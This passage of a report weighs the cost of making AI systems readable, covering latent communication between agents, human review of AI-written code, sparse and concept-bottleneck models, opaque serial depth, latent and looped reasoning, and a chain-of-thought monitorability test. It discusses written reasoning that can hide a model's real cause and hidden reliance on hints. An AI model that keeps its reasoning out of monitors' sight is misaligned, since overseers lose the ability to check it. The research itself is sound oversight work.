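If a team of agents that communicates in text gets an answer wrong, a developer can read the messages and may find that the planner misread the question. The messages can also leave out the real cause, as a single model's written reasoning sometimes does. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that converts its agents' unwritten steps into text, but there is no written original to check the conversion against.

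Text also moves easily between models. Zhang and colleagues switched the agent that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the new model. Liu and colleagues moved their agent from Qwen to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it scored 75%, compared with 45% for the starting version. A company that replaces its model every few months can therefore keep most of the work it put into its wrapper and prompts. LatentMAS, by contrast, inserts one agent's cache into the matching layers of the next, which works when both run the same model. Most other methods for passing activations between models need extra training.

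People can also correct text. If a plan contains a mistake, a user can change the sentence before the solver reads it, which no one can do with a key-value cache.

Whether these benefits justify the cost depends on how often someone uses them. Suppose a run costs 4 cents with text and 1 cent with activations, and an undetected error costs $10. The extra 3 cents pays for itself if text prevents one more error in about every 333 runs. But a person has to notice the error, and that person's time may be the main expense of a readable system. If checking a run takes two minutes at $60 an hour, the check costs $2, or about 67 times as much as the extra computing. Reading every run is then worthwhile only if it prevents an error in at least one run out of five.

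### Do people read the code?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

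The company reached the target after ten months, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried a label saying that AI had written them. The total number was 3.1 times higher than in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
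| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People still reviewed more changes than before, because the total had grown to about three times its old size. But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of such changes rose roughly ninefold. Approvals without a comment held steady at around half of all pull requests, and they don't prove that the reviewer read the code carefully.

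He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly dropped. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and fixes were no more common after AI-written changes. They caution that these measures miss many defects and are weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its AI spending, so other companies may have seen less change.

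The most frequent reader of the company's code is now another AI system. ELITE's results suggest that readable code still helps an AI reader, but an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. The study covers ordinary commercial software, and human reviewers would find it even harder to keep up with a self-editing agent. ELITE attempted about 16 modifications an hour, which would leave a human reviewer less than four minutes for each.

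## What does it cost to build a neural network whose parts can be read?

Making an agent's prompts and code readable does not make the model at its centre any less opaque. Some researchers therefore try to design or train models so that their parts have readable meanings, instead of explaining the models afterwards. This approach is called interpretability by construction. They disagree about whether such a model has to perform worse.

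### Does a tax have to exist?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her argument mainly concerns structured data, or tables whose columns already have useful meanings, such as a person's age. On such data, a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a large neural network.

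COMPAS, a proprietary program, estimates the chance that police will arrest a person again, and US courts have used it in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 inputs, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is equally accurate. Using fewer inputs also reduces the risk of data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Rudin adds that companies can charge for a secret model but have no obvious way to make money from three public rules.

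Legibility can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. But readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses "Rashomon set" for all the models that perform nearly as well as the best one. If the set is large, it is likely to contain a simple model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains this geometrically. If every possible model is a point, with similar models close together and simple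 models scattered among the complex ones, a large enough region of good models will include at least one simple model.

Noise helps create such regions. Two people with the same age and criminal record may behave differently, so a complex model gains little from the extra detail it can represent. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), analysts respond to noise by choosing simpler kinds of model, and a larger fraction of those models then perform well.

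*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that a Rashomon set is likely to be large if many different kinds of algorithm perform similarly. They don't on language, where no list of rules writes essays or working programs anywhere near as well as a transformer does. Tokens also lack the ready-made meanings that Rudin's argument relies on. The token "bank" could refer to money or a river, so the model has to build more useful features, and these are the parts that nobody can read. Text is also noisy, since many words could come next, but developers train on so much of it that larger models keep improving.

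Having many good models doesn't guarantee that one of them is readable. If a developer trains the same transformer twice from different random starting weights, the two versions may perform equally well and be equally opaque. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) finds that many different models perform about equally well on most real tables of data, which is called the Rashomon effect, but notes that it is easy to construct cases with very few good models. Researchers therefore have to measure how much performance a language model loses when it is made readable.

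### Setting most of the weights to zero

A neuron in a transformer is one of the intermediate numbers that a layer computes. In an ordinary "dense" model, each neuron connects to thousands of others and is active on many unrelated inputs. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to discourage this by allowing each neuron only a few connections. The team, at OpenAI, trained small transformers on Python code. After each training update, they kept the largest weights in every matrix, ignoring plus and minus signs, and set the rest to zero. Here is the same operation on a tiny matrix, keeping two weights out of nine:

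```
 0.9  -0.1   0.2           0.9    0     0
 0.1   0.3  -0.7    →       0     0   -0.7
-0.2   0.1   0.1            0     0     0
```

Training started with all the weights in use and gradually set more of them to zero, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

To score interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that could still do it. The search works as follows:

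1. Every node gets an on/off switch. Nodes include neurons and the channels that carry information between layers.
2. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data.
3. An optimizer adjusts the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes still on.
4. The search stops at the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

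The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the number of edges, or nonzero weights, in each of the 20 circuits. Lower is better, and using a geometric mean keeps one huge circuit from dominating the score. The capability score is the model's loss when predicting ordinary code.

At the same capability, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. When the team switched off only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the model needed those nodes. Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions, perhaps because more connections were possible during training.

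These models were small, typically with eight layers and an input limit of 256 tokens. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Why sparse models need so much computing

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar capability, both in training and in use. In return, the sparse models' circuits are 16 times smaller.

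One cause is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, the specialised block-multiplying units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. A program that skips the zeros does fewer operations, but it usually has to use the slower part of the chip.

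The training method also wastes computation. It calculates updates for the full matrices because a connection now at zero might become useful later, and many neurons stop contributing during training. Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could reduce these inefficiencies. But they don't expect sparse models to match dense ones even on specially designed chips, which would need extra space for the wiring that carries each weight separately. They conclude that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

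### A circuit small enough to draw

One of the 20 tasks is to close a quoted string in Python. The closing quote must match the opening one, single or double, so the model has to keep track of which kind opened the string.

It does this with an attention head, a component that copies information between tokens. Each earlier token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query. The head takes a weighted average of the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. In simplified numbers, the circuit's signals for `("hello world` look like this:

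```
                       ("    hello   world
quote detector (key)    1      0       0
quote type (value)     +1      0       0
```

The circuit has four steps:

1. The embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, put the two kinds of opening quote into different channels.
2. The first layer combines these channels into two neurons. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.
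3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query is a positive constant, so the head gives most weight to the opening quote and copies its type to the last token.
4. A positive result raises the probability of `")`, and a negative one raises the probability of `')`.

The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its main components have only 41 connections in the model, including those nine, so Gao and colleagues are hopeful that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task beforehand. They spent roughly one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand.

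Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so the measurement shrinks as the list gets longer. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for one bracket, but two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that it does. Lengthening the list also caused this error in similarly capable dense models.

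Gao and colleagues predicted a mistake by reading the circuit before they saw the mistake happen, which is strong evidence that the circuit is legible. But the circuit's components have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the components they left out of their description have another 1,217. They think the circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

### Linking sparse models to dense ones

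Even if sparse models can't compete with dense models, they might help people understand them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests getting around the inefficiency of sparse models by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or by finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability.

In a first attempt at extraction, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each stage. A bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a finished model's activations into more readable features. They then changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon,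 showed a weaker effect in the expected direction.

This still requires training a sparse model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid that step by decomposing the weights of already trained dense models.

### Can a readable circuit be wrong?

A small circuit that does the task might not show how the full model does it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports training similar models on simple stories and mostly reproducing the smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the model should follow a clause about a man with "is" and a clause about a woman with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, while the sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. So the search can assemble a circuit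 for behaviour that the model doesn't have.

In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. Every example in the search paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. The full model wasn't relying on this shortcut, because it gave the right word an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender. But many of the circuits relied on it and failed almost completely on such pairs.

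Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori's version also set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI's froze them at their average values. Drori suspects that averages give more faithful but larger circuits. The 16-fold figure therefore depends on a search method that can produce misleading circuits, although the successful prediction about long lists shows that at least one of OpenAI's circuits captured part of how the model actually works.

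Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study what single weights do rather than studying circuits. They set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short Python function to describe those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". To test the description, they restore the weight only where the function returns true, and then only where it returns false.

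Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only in the parts of the text that the description covers cuts the increase to 0.001, the description accounts for 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.009, the rest of the text accounts for 10%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 10%, so it is 90% here. A description passes if it scores at least 75% and covers no more than half of the text.

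In tests on fresh text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable short description. The figure was 9.6% for one of Drori's sparse models, 1.5% for a dense model of the same design, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best of these models, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no such description.

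Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also describe two older ways to make transformers readable. Tracr, from 2023, compiles a human-written program into a transformer's weights. The weights then have source code, but nobody knows how to write a program that does what a large language model does. The Softmax Linear Unit, from 2022, replaces one mathematical function inside the network. It increased the share of neurons that correspond to a single concept without making the model worse at predicting text, so a modest gain in legibility may require almost no loss in performance.

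### Predicting through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, make one layer readable instead of every weight. A network first estimates a set of named concepts, and a simple formula then makes the prediction from those estimates alone:

```
input x  →  concepts c  →  prediction y
```

A bird classifier might score "cardinal" as 2 × (red feathers) + 1.5 × (crest). If it estimates 0.9 for red feathers and 0.8 for a crest, the score is 3.0. A user who can see that the bird has no crest can change 0.8 to 0, and the score falls to 1.8. The developer needs labels for concepts such as red feathers and crests as well as for the birds, which makes the data more expensive.

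The main problem is leakage, in which the concept values carry extra information that their names don't describe. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as

```
leakage = the model's accuracy − the best accuracy possible from the true concepts
```

or zero if this is negative. Suppose two equally common species have exactly the same concept labels. Nobody could tell them apart from the labels more than half the time. If a bottleneck model is right 90% of the time, its leakage is 40 percentage points. It might, for instance, output 0.91 for "crest" on one species and 0.94 on the other, and the formula could use the difference. Someone reading the concepts would see two birds with crests and miss the real reason for the prediction.

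Leakage also distorts measurements of how much accuracy is lost by making a model legible, because a leaky model can match an opaque model's accuracy partly by being opaque itself. The obvious remedy is to round each concept's value to 0 or 1, as "hard" bottleneck models do. Another approach represents each concept with a list of numbers to recover lost accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this tends to increase leakage.

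Recent tests show that the problem persists. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that models whose "concepts" are random words still score far above chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that replaces a model's concept estimates with the correct values. The replacement should help a model whose estimates carry only information about the concepts, but it hurts a leaky one by erasing the hidden information. In experiments on small images, using the correct values improved three designs, including a hard bottleneck, but sharply reduced the accuracy of a fourth, LF-CBM.

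### Steerling-8B

Language is a difficult case for bottlenecks because named concepts rarely determine the next word. The concept "dessert", for example, doesn't determine whether the next word should be "cake" or "pie". Generative versions from 2024 onwards therefore added a second channel for information that the named concepts leave out.

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs used this approach in a language model with eight billion parameters, which Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) calls the first inherently interpretable language model. It is a diffusion model, which means it fills in blanked-out tokens, several at a time, instead of always writing the next one. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains how it works. After the last transformer layer, a concept module splits the activations into three parts:

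```
activations = 33,732 named concepts + 101,196 unnamed concepts + remainder
```

The step from activations to token scores is linear, so each token's score splits exactly into the same three parts. If "cake" gets 3.0 from named concepts, 1.0 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder, its score is 4.5. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of the answer were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

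The module makes up about 4% of the model's parameters and, by Guide Labs' formula, adds a similar share to the computation per token. An automated annotator produced the concept labels by processing about 1.5 trillion tokens. Assuming two operations per parameter for each token, running the annotator took around 2% as much computation as training Steerling, not counting the work of building the list of concepts.

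The effect on quality is harder to determine. Guide Labs trained small models with and without the module and concluded that it causes a small, fixed offset and not a penalty that grows with scale. But the fitted curves are hard to take literally. For ordinary left-to-right models, they put the lowest loss achievable with unlimited computing at 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them, which would mean that concepts eventually make a model much better. Guide Labs explains that the long list of concepts weighs down the smallest models, making improvement with size look too steep. (At 10 million parameters, the module is 89% of the model.)

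Steerling also used about 250 times as much computing as the largest of these test models. The comparison at full size is with other developers' models, not with a copy of Steerling that lacks concepts. Here are the average scores on Guide Labs' seven benchmarks, and on the five that don't test maths:

| Model | All seven | Without maths |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 61.8% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 64.0% |
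| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 64.3% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 70.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 66.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 76.9% |

Guide Labs emphasises that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average of these models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. However, its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes from the maths tests. Late in training, Guide Labs added a mixture that included specialised maths data, and Steerling's score on school maths problems rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. Without the maths tests, Steerling comes last. That could be due to its smaller computing budget, its training data, the diffusion method or the concepts, and these figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

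In a smaller experiment, Guide Labs trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, with and without the remainder. Without it, all information has to pass through the named and unnamed concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending from four options, fell from about 36% to 31% when the remainder was removed. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Guide Labs kept the remainder in Steerling for this reason.

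### How much of Steerling can people read?

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to Steerling's token scores. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, which have no human description, so the share a person can read by name is lower.

The concept names may also be unreliable. Each concept's contribution to the final score in *Steerling-8B* is exact, so a forum post was partly wrong to object that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. But a value labelled "Risk and Danger" could still carry other information. To limit this leakage, Guide Labs began training with the correct concept values in place of the model's own estimates, but it phased them out completely by the end, so leakage could return. None of Guide Labs' four main interpretability metrics checks for leakage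 by shuffling the labels or substituting correct ones.

Even without leakage, the module explains only the last step. The 32 transformer layers that produce the concept values are as hard to read as any others. If "Risk and Danger" is active, a user can see how much it affected each word but not why the question activated it.

### Comparing the taxes

These designs have different goals, and nobody has tested them all on the same task. The table gives the cost in both forms of the legibility tax where the sources allow it:

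| Design | Accuracy lost at equal cost | Computing needed at equal capability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rules instead of COMPAS | None | No extra | Structured data, not language |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Not measured in comparable units | 100–1,000× | Small models only |
| Concept module with a remainder | Unknown at full size | At least 1.04×, plus labelling | One 8B model, with no matching opaque version |
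| Concept module without a remainder | About 5 points on HellaSwag | Unknown | Small models only |

The two language-model methods need very different amounts of compute. Guide Labs used about 161,000 GPU-hours for Steerling's main training run, which took three weeks on 320 chips. If the ratio for weight-sparse models held at that size, an equally capable weight-sparse model would need 16 million to 161 million GPU-hours, or 6 to 58 years on the same chips.

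The extra computing would provide a different kind of legibility, though. In a weight-sparse model, a researcher can sometimes follow a computation from input to answer, as with the quotation marks. Steerling gives users a list of topics that influenced each word. That may be enough to notice that a model is using a topic it should ignore, but it wouldn't have revealed the error with long lists.

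## What does it cost to make a model reason in words?

Weight-sparse transformers and concept modules make part of a model's internal computation readable. A chain of thought leaves the internals as they are, but the model does some of its work in ordinary text that anyone can read. Writing this text takes time and computing power, so researchers have built models that keep more of their reasoning in activations. How much these models gain by writing less is one measure of the disadvantage of readable reasoning.

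### Why long problems pass through text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Suppose a model has to take a number, square it, add 1, keep the remainder after dividing by some large number, and repeat this 100 times. Each round needs the result of the previous one, and nobody knows a shortcut. If each round takes five layers, a 60-layer model can complete only 12 of the 100 rounds before it runs out of layers.

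The model keeps activations from earlier tokens in its key-value cache, but as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, each layer can read only what lower layers produced for those tokens. A result from layer 60 therefore can't return to layer 1 for more work unless the model writes it down as a token. If the model writes down its result after 12 rounds, the next pass starts from that result and has 60 more layers to work with. Eight written results are enough for it to finish the job.

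*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) uses this reasoning to argue that transformers have to think out loud on hard enough tasks. A task is hard in this sense when its steps depend on each other. Adding 1,000 numbers takes a lot of work but isn't hard in this sense, because a model can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds.

### Counting opaque serial depth

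Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), at Google DeepMind, turned the argument into a measurement in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a computation into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as an addition, and mark the points where it passes through something readable, usually a token. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent operations between two such points, in the shallowest arrangement that computes the same thing. They exclude impossibly large arrangements, because a giant look-up table could compute almost anything in few steps. Nobody can usually find the shallowest arrangement, so they calculate an upper limit on the depth.

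Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. ReLU is an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

```
first hidden layer:    multiply (1), ReLU (1)                      2
second hidden layer:   multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1)  4
output:                multiply (1), add four numbers (2)            3

total  9
```

Adding four numbers counts as 2 steps because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the sums. Running this network ten times would give a depth of 90 if each output were passed to the next run as an unexplained number, but the depth would still be 9 if each output were a readable word.

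For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limit on depth is 4,490 elementary operations for the version with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. So with 27 times as many parameters, the limit is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 operations to the larger figure. Each operation is far smaller than a step of reasoning. Multiplying a list of 8,192 numbers by a matrix, for example, takes 14 of them.

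A model's design can affect its depth much more than its size does. If the 27-billion-parameter model passed 100 opaque vectors from step to step instead of 100 tokens, its depth would be about 1.2 million. An opaque memory that lasts from one conversation to the next would remove any fixed limit on depth. But a more efficient design can also be shallower. Mixture-of-experts models save computation by using only some of their weights for each token. One with 11 billion active parameters had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B under the same automated count, probably mostly because it had fewer layers.

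The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a more specific but fairly permissive rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). A token counts if the model first learned it by imitating material that people can understand, and if nobody has since altered the model to use it as a different kind of data. For an ordinary transformer, with logarithms rounded up, the depth is then roughly

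```
layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)
```

With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running the same layers twice before each token would double the total. No open model that reasons in text has a total above 17,000.

Developers can calculate this figure before they train a model, which they can't do with a test of its behaviour. But the figure doesn't account for later training that makes the text hard to follow. It can also be misleadingly high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure because of long chains of operations that each take very little compute, which *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* treats as a flaw in the definition.

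### How much a token can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A vector of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers holds 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much. This difference in capacity doesn't by itself show that text wastes almost all of a model's thinking.

But the model's cache also holds the activations from every earlier position, so text is a bottleneck only for information that has to go back to the bottom layer. The model can also write more than one token. Many intermediate results are small, too. Any five-digit number fits in 17 bits, and using more bits to represent it wouldn't make it more useful.

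A network cannot use every bit of a vector, because small errors would build up over hundreds of steps if the finest digits mattered. Wang, Cai and colleagues add random noise to the vectors during training so that their model learns to tolerate such errors. The agents in LatentMAS also saved far less time than expected from their theoretical capacity.

### Coconut

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model does in its activations without writing it down. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version called Coconut. Like LatentMAS, Coconut feeds the last layer's activations back in as the next input instead of a token, but it doesn't first adjust them to resemble ordinary inputs.

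An untrained model can't make sense of such inputs, so the team, at Meta, introduced them gradually:

1. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on problems with written solutions.
2. They replaced the first written step of each solution with one or two vectors and trained again.
3. They replaced the second step, then the third, until no written reasoning remained.

They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles. In ProsQA, the harder of the two, the model has to find a path through made-up statements like "Every yumpus is a rempus". The table gives accuracy and the average number of steps, counting both tokens and vectors:

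| | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9%, 25.0 | 98.8%, 92.5 | 77.5%, 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1%, 8.2 | 99.8%, 9.0 | 97.0%, 14.2 |
| Same gradual training, no vectors | 21.6%, 2.3 | 99.9%, 3.0 | 95.5%, 8.2 |
| Answer only | 16.5%, 2.2 | 93.8%, 3.0 | 76.7%, 8.2 |

Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result by saying that a vector can hold several possible paths at once, while text commits the model to one. In one puzzle, the model's first choice had a probability of 0.33, but a step later it gave 0.87 to a branch that started from a different choice. However, a model with the same gradual training and no vectors scored 95.5% (third row of the table). This weakens the explanation, because the training accounts for nearly all of the advantage over text.

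On GSM8K, Coconut's vectors added 12.5 points, but written reasoning still scored 8.8 points higher, using three times as many steps. When Hao and colleagues forced text models to skip steps to save tokens, the models' accuracy fell quickly, and Coconut did better for the same number of steps. So vectors were more efficient when steps were limited, but text was better when the model could write a full solution. During training, however, Coconut has to compute its vectors one after another, while an ordinary transformer processes a whole text at once.

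### Looped transformers

A looped transformer gets more depth by running some of its layers repeatedly before it writes each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built the best-known early example, Huginn, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has eight layers. The first two read the input, the middle four form the loop, and the last two produce the token:

```
e   = first two layers (input)
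s₀  = random numbers
s₁  = loop (e, s₀)
s₂  = loop (e, s₁)
...
next token = last two layers (s₃₂)
```

With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The team randomly varied the number of loops during training, so a user can choose more loops for a harder problem.

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters but needed about as much training computation per token as a model with 32 billion. On general benchmarks, it roughly matched OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Huginn used about 1.5 times as much training compute as OLMo-7B, estimated by multiplying parameters by tokens and counting Huginn as a 32-billion-parameter model. The comparison is rough because Geiping and colleagues used a largely untested mix of data and had the resources for only one full run. They also trained a version that used the loop only once. After 180 billion training tokens each,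 the looped model scored about 9% on GSM8K and the single-pass version about 2%. But the looped model did many times more computation on each token, so this doesn't show that looping is efficient.

More loops also failed to replace written reasoning. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Huginn did much worse on GSM8K when it was given extra loops instead of being allowed to write out its reasoning. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues that looped models can in principle simulate a chain of thought, so the result may reflect Huginn's training more than a limit on looping.

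### Looping at equal compute

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) made a fairer comparison in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*. They trained 116 small models, some with 20 separate layers and others that reached the same depth by looping. Models of the same width therefore did nearly the same computation per token. The results fit this formula, where r is the number of loops:

```
effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × looped parameters
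```

The exponent would be 1 if repeating a block helped as much as adding new layers, and 0 if it didn't help at all. It was 0.46, so running a block four times helps about as much as having 1.9 separate blocks but requires the computation of four. A looped model with 410 million parameters therefore performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. The disadvantage persisted in a test with about 20 times more compute. Better connections between loops raised the exponent to 0.65.

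These figures measure text prediction, and looping does better on reasoning tests. *CHASE* (2026) also found that ordinary models predicted text best at equal compute, but looped models were competitive on other tasks and sometimes better. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared looped and deeper models that fill in blanked-out text. With similar computation per training step, the looped model scored higher than the deeper one on GSM8K, by 2.7 points with eight loops and 3.4 points with 16.

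The strongest claims for looping often compare models by parameter count. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that its Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match models with up to 12 billion. Ouro runs all its layers four times, so the larger version does roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with ten billion parameters. This design saves memory for weights, which matters on a phone, but little computation. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that a standard cache uses more memory because it stores separate entries for every loop, and that each loop makes the user wait longer. In *LoopMTP* (2026), three to nine loops took 2.49 to 7.05 times as much computation as a model of the same size without looping.

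"Equal compute" is also ambiguous. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model with an ordinary one that needs the same compute in use, but the looped model takes 1.4 times as much compute to train. All these tests compare looped networks with ordinary ones, and both kinds can also write out their reasoning. The tests therefore measure the benefit of extra silent depth, which isn't quite the same as the efficiency lost by making a model reason in words.

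### Sending more than a token

Wang, Cai and colleagues came closer to measuring how much the text bottleneck itself limits a model. Their full-bandwidth transformer writes an ordinary token at every step, but also combines it with the top layer's activations and feeds both back to the bottom layer. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

Training is more expensive, since each token's input now depends on the activations from the token before. The team approximates this by running the model over the whole text two or three times, and only late in training. The table shows their results for models with a billion parameters, after instruction tuning. I count compute as tokens times the average number of runs over them, including the tuning:

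| Model | Compute (billions) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 218 | 62.9% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 38.6% |
| Full-bandwidth | 310 | 67.9% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 39.8% |
| Standard | 418 | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
| Full-bandwidth | 654 | 70.7% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 41.4% |
| Standard | 1,018 | 70.1% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 41.9% |

The smaller full-bandwidth model came within a point of the middle standard model on all four tests, with about three-quarters of the compute. The legibility tax on training is therefore about 1.35. The larger full-bandwidth model beat the biggest standard model on the two maths tests but lost on the two coding tests. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) describes a similar design that passes a high-level state to the next token. At 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters, that design also predicted text better than a standard model with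 equivalent training compute.

A saving of a quarter matters on an expensive training run, but it is tiny compared with the 8,000-fold difference in raw capacity. Feedback has a much larger effect on opaque serial depth, because it creates a path that never passes through text. Wang, Cai and colleagues point out that it doesn't make the whole computation deeper, since the model was already working token by token. But under Redwood's measure, the roughly 1,000 passes needed to write 1,000 tokens would count as one opaque chain, even though the model writes readable text throughout.

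That text may also become less complete. Before instruction tuning, the full-bandwidth model often wrote shorter solutions, which would make sense if it kept some intermediate results in the vectors. The effect shrank after tuning on examples that spelled out every step.

### Do loops make written reasoning less informative?

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested looped models in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, partly because of speculation that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops its layers. They put a suggested answer in the prompt and asked a second model, acting as monitor, whether the written reasoning disclosed reliance on that answer.

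The score adjusts for correct answers that the model would have reached without the suggestion. If the suggestion raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, at least 30 of every 80 correct answers, or 37.5%, are due to it. If the monitor flags 30% of the correct answers, the score is 30 / 37.5, or 80%.

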